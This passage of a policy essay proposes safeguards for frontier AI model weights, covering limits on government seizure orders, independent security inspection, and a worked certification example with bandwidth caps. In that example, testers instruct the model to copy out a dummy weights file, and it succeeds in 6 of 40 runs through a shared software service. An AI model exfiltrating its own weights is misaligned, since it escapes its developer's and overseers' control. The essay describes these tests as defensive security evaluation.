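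The Center for American Progress, a think tank, accepts that the executive branch should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule it. Under ARI's version, the restriction would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. These limits apply to orders to stop using a model, but an order to hand one over is at least as dangerous and needs its own limits. A law could require that a court approve any transfer of weights to the government, that the developer's register list every government copy, and that the courts or a congressional committee receive a record of what officials used each one for.

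The agency that guards the weights should also never hold the weights or their decryption keys. It can write requirements and test defences with a dummy file, just as the NRC's mock attackers can test a nuclear plant's security without taking its uranium.

Governments also inspect themselves poorly. The Energy Department sets and checks the security at its own weapons sites, where the NRC has no authority. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. Investigators found that broken cameras had not been repaired for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. If a government runs its own copy of a frontier model, an outside body should check the security of that copy too.

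These arrangements would make a diversion harder to keep secret, because more people would have to know about it, but they would not stop a government determined to ignore its own law. Other countries may reasonably want more assurance than that, and no existing institution can provide it.

### One model from test to certificate

Suppose a developer is planning a model for internal use, with two terabytes of weights. Nine months before training ends, while there is still time to prepare the protection, the developer tells the safety body what it expects the model to be able to do. The safety body expects the model to be much better at hacking than any open-weight model, so it provisionally sets the required protection at SL4.

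The security body already has a list of requirements for that level. For this model it names three attackers: a leading state hacking group conducting a standard operation, an engineer who has taken a bribe, and the model itself. It assumes that a thief could compress the weights to 125 gigabytes and wants the transfer to take at least 30 days, because OpenAI needed more than three weeks to respond fully in 2026:

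highest permitted rate = 1 trillion bits ÷ 2.59 million seconds ≈ 0.39 megabits per second

That allows about 4.2 gigabytes a day to leave, which is plenty for the text that staff need.

During training, the safety body tests an early version of the model inside the protected building. Its testers remove the model's refusals and find that it adds little danger in biology but has a lead of about six months in hacking, which confirms SL4 as the right security level. They then put the model in a replica of the company's network, with the permissions it will have in actual use, and tell it to copy out a dummy weights file. It succeeds in 6 of 40 runs, each time through a shared service that supplies software. The safety body requires the company to separate that service before it will grant approval.

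After the developer has done so, the model fails in all 59 runs. If the runs were independent, the safety body could be 95% confident that the model's chance of success in each run is at most 5%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real limit is less certain. Still, 59 runs with a model cost far less than 59 exercises with human attackers, and the safety body can repeat them after every change.

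An auditor assigned by the safety body now checks the settings, the approvals and the register of copies. A team from the security body starts with a stolen employee account and looks for another dummy file. It finds the file in a backup store outside the protected building, where the developer had also left an old version of the real weights. The developer deletes the backup, and the team's next attempt fails.

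The safety body issues a certificate that lists the model version, the building, the data limit and the model's permissions. The certificate lasts six months but lapses earlier if the developer trains a more capable version, gives the model new access or moves the weights, or if the security body revises its description of the attackers. The public learns the level, the date and that the first exercise exposed a weakness. Only the two bodies and the developer see the details.

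Three months later the developer decides to sell access to the model. Sending answers to customers would exceed the limit of 0.39 megabits per second, so the certificate does not cover the new service. Unless the security body finds another way to meet SL4, perhaps with chips that keep the weights encrypted, the model stays inside the company.

Once an open-weight model matches the developer's model in every dangerous ability, the safety body can relax the protections against theft. It should keep the limits on what the model may do inside the company's network, because the availability of an open-weight equivalent does not make the developer's own agents safer.
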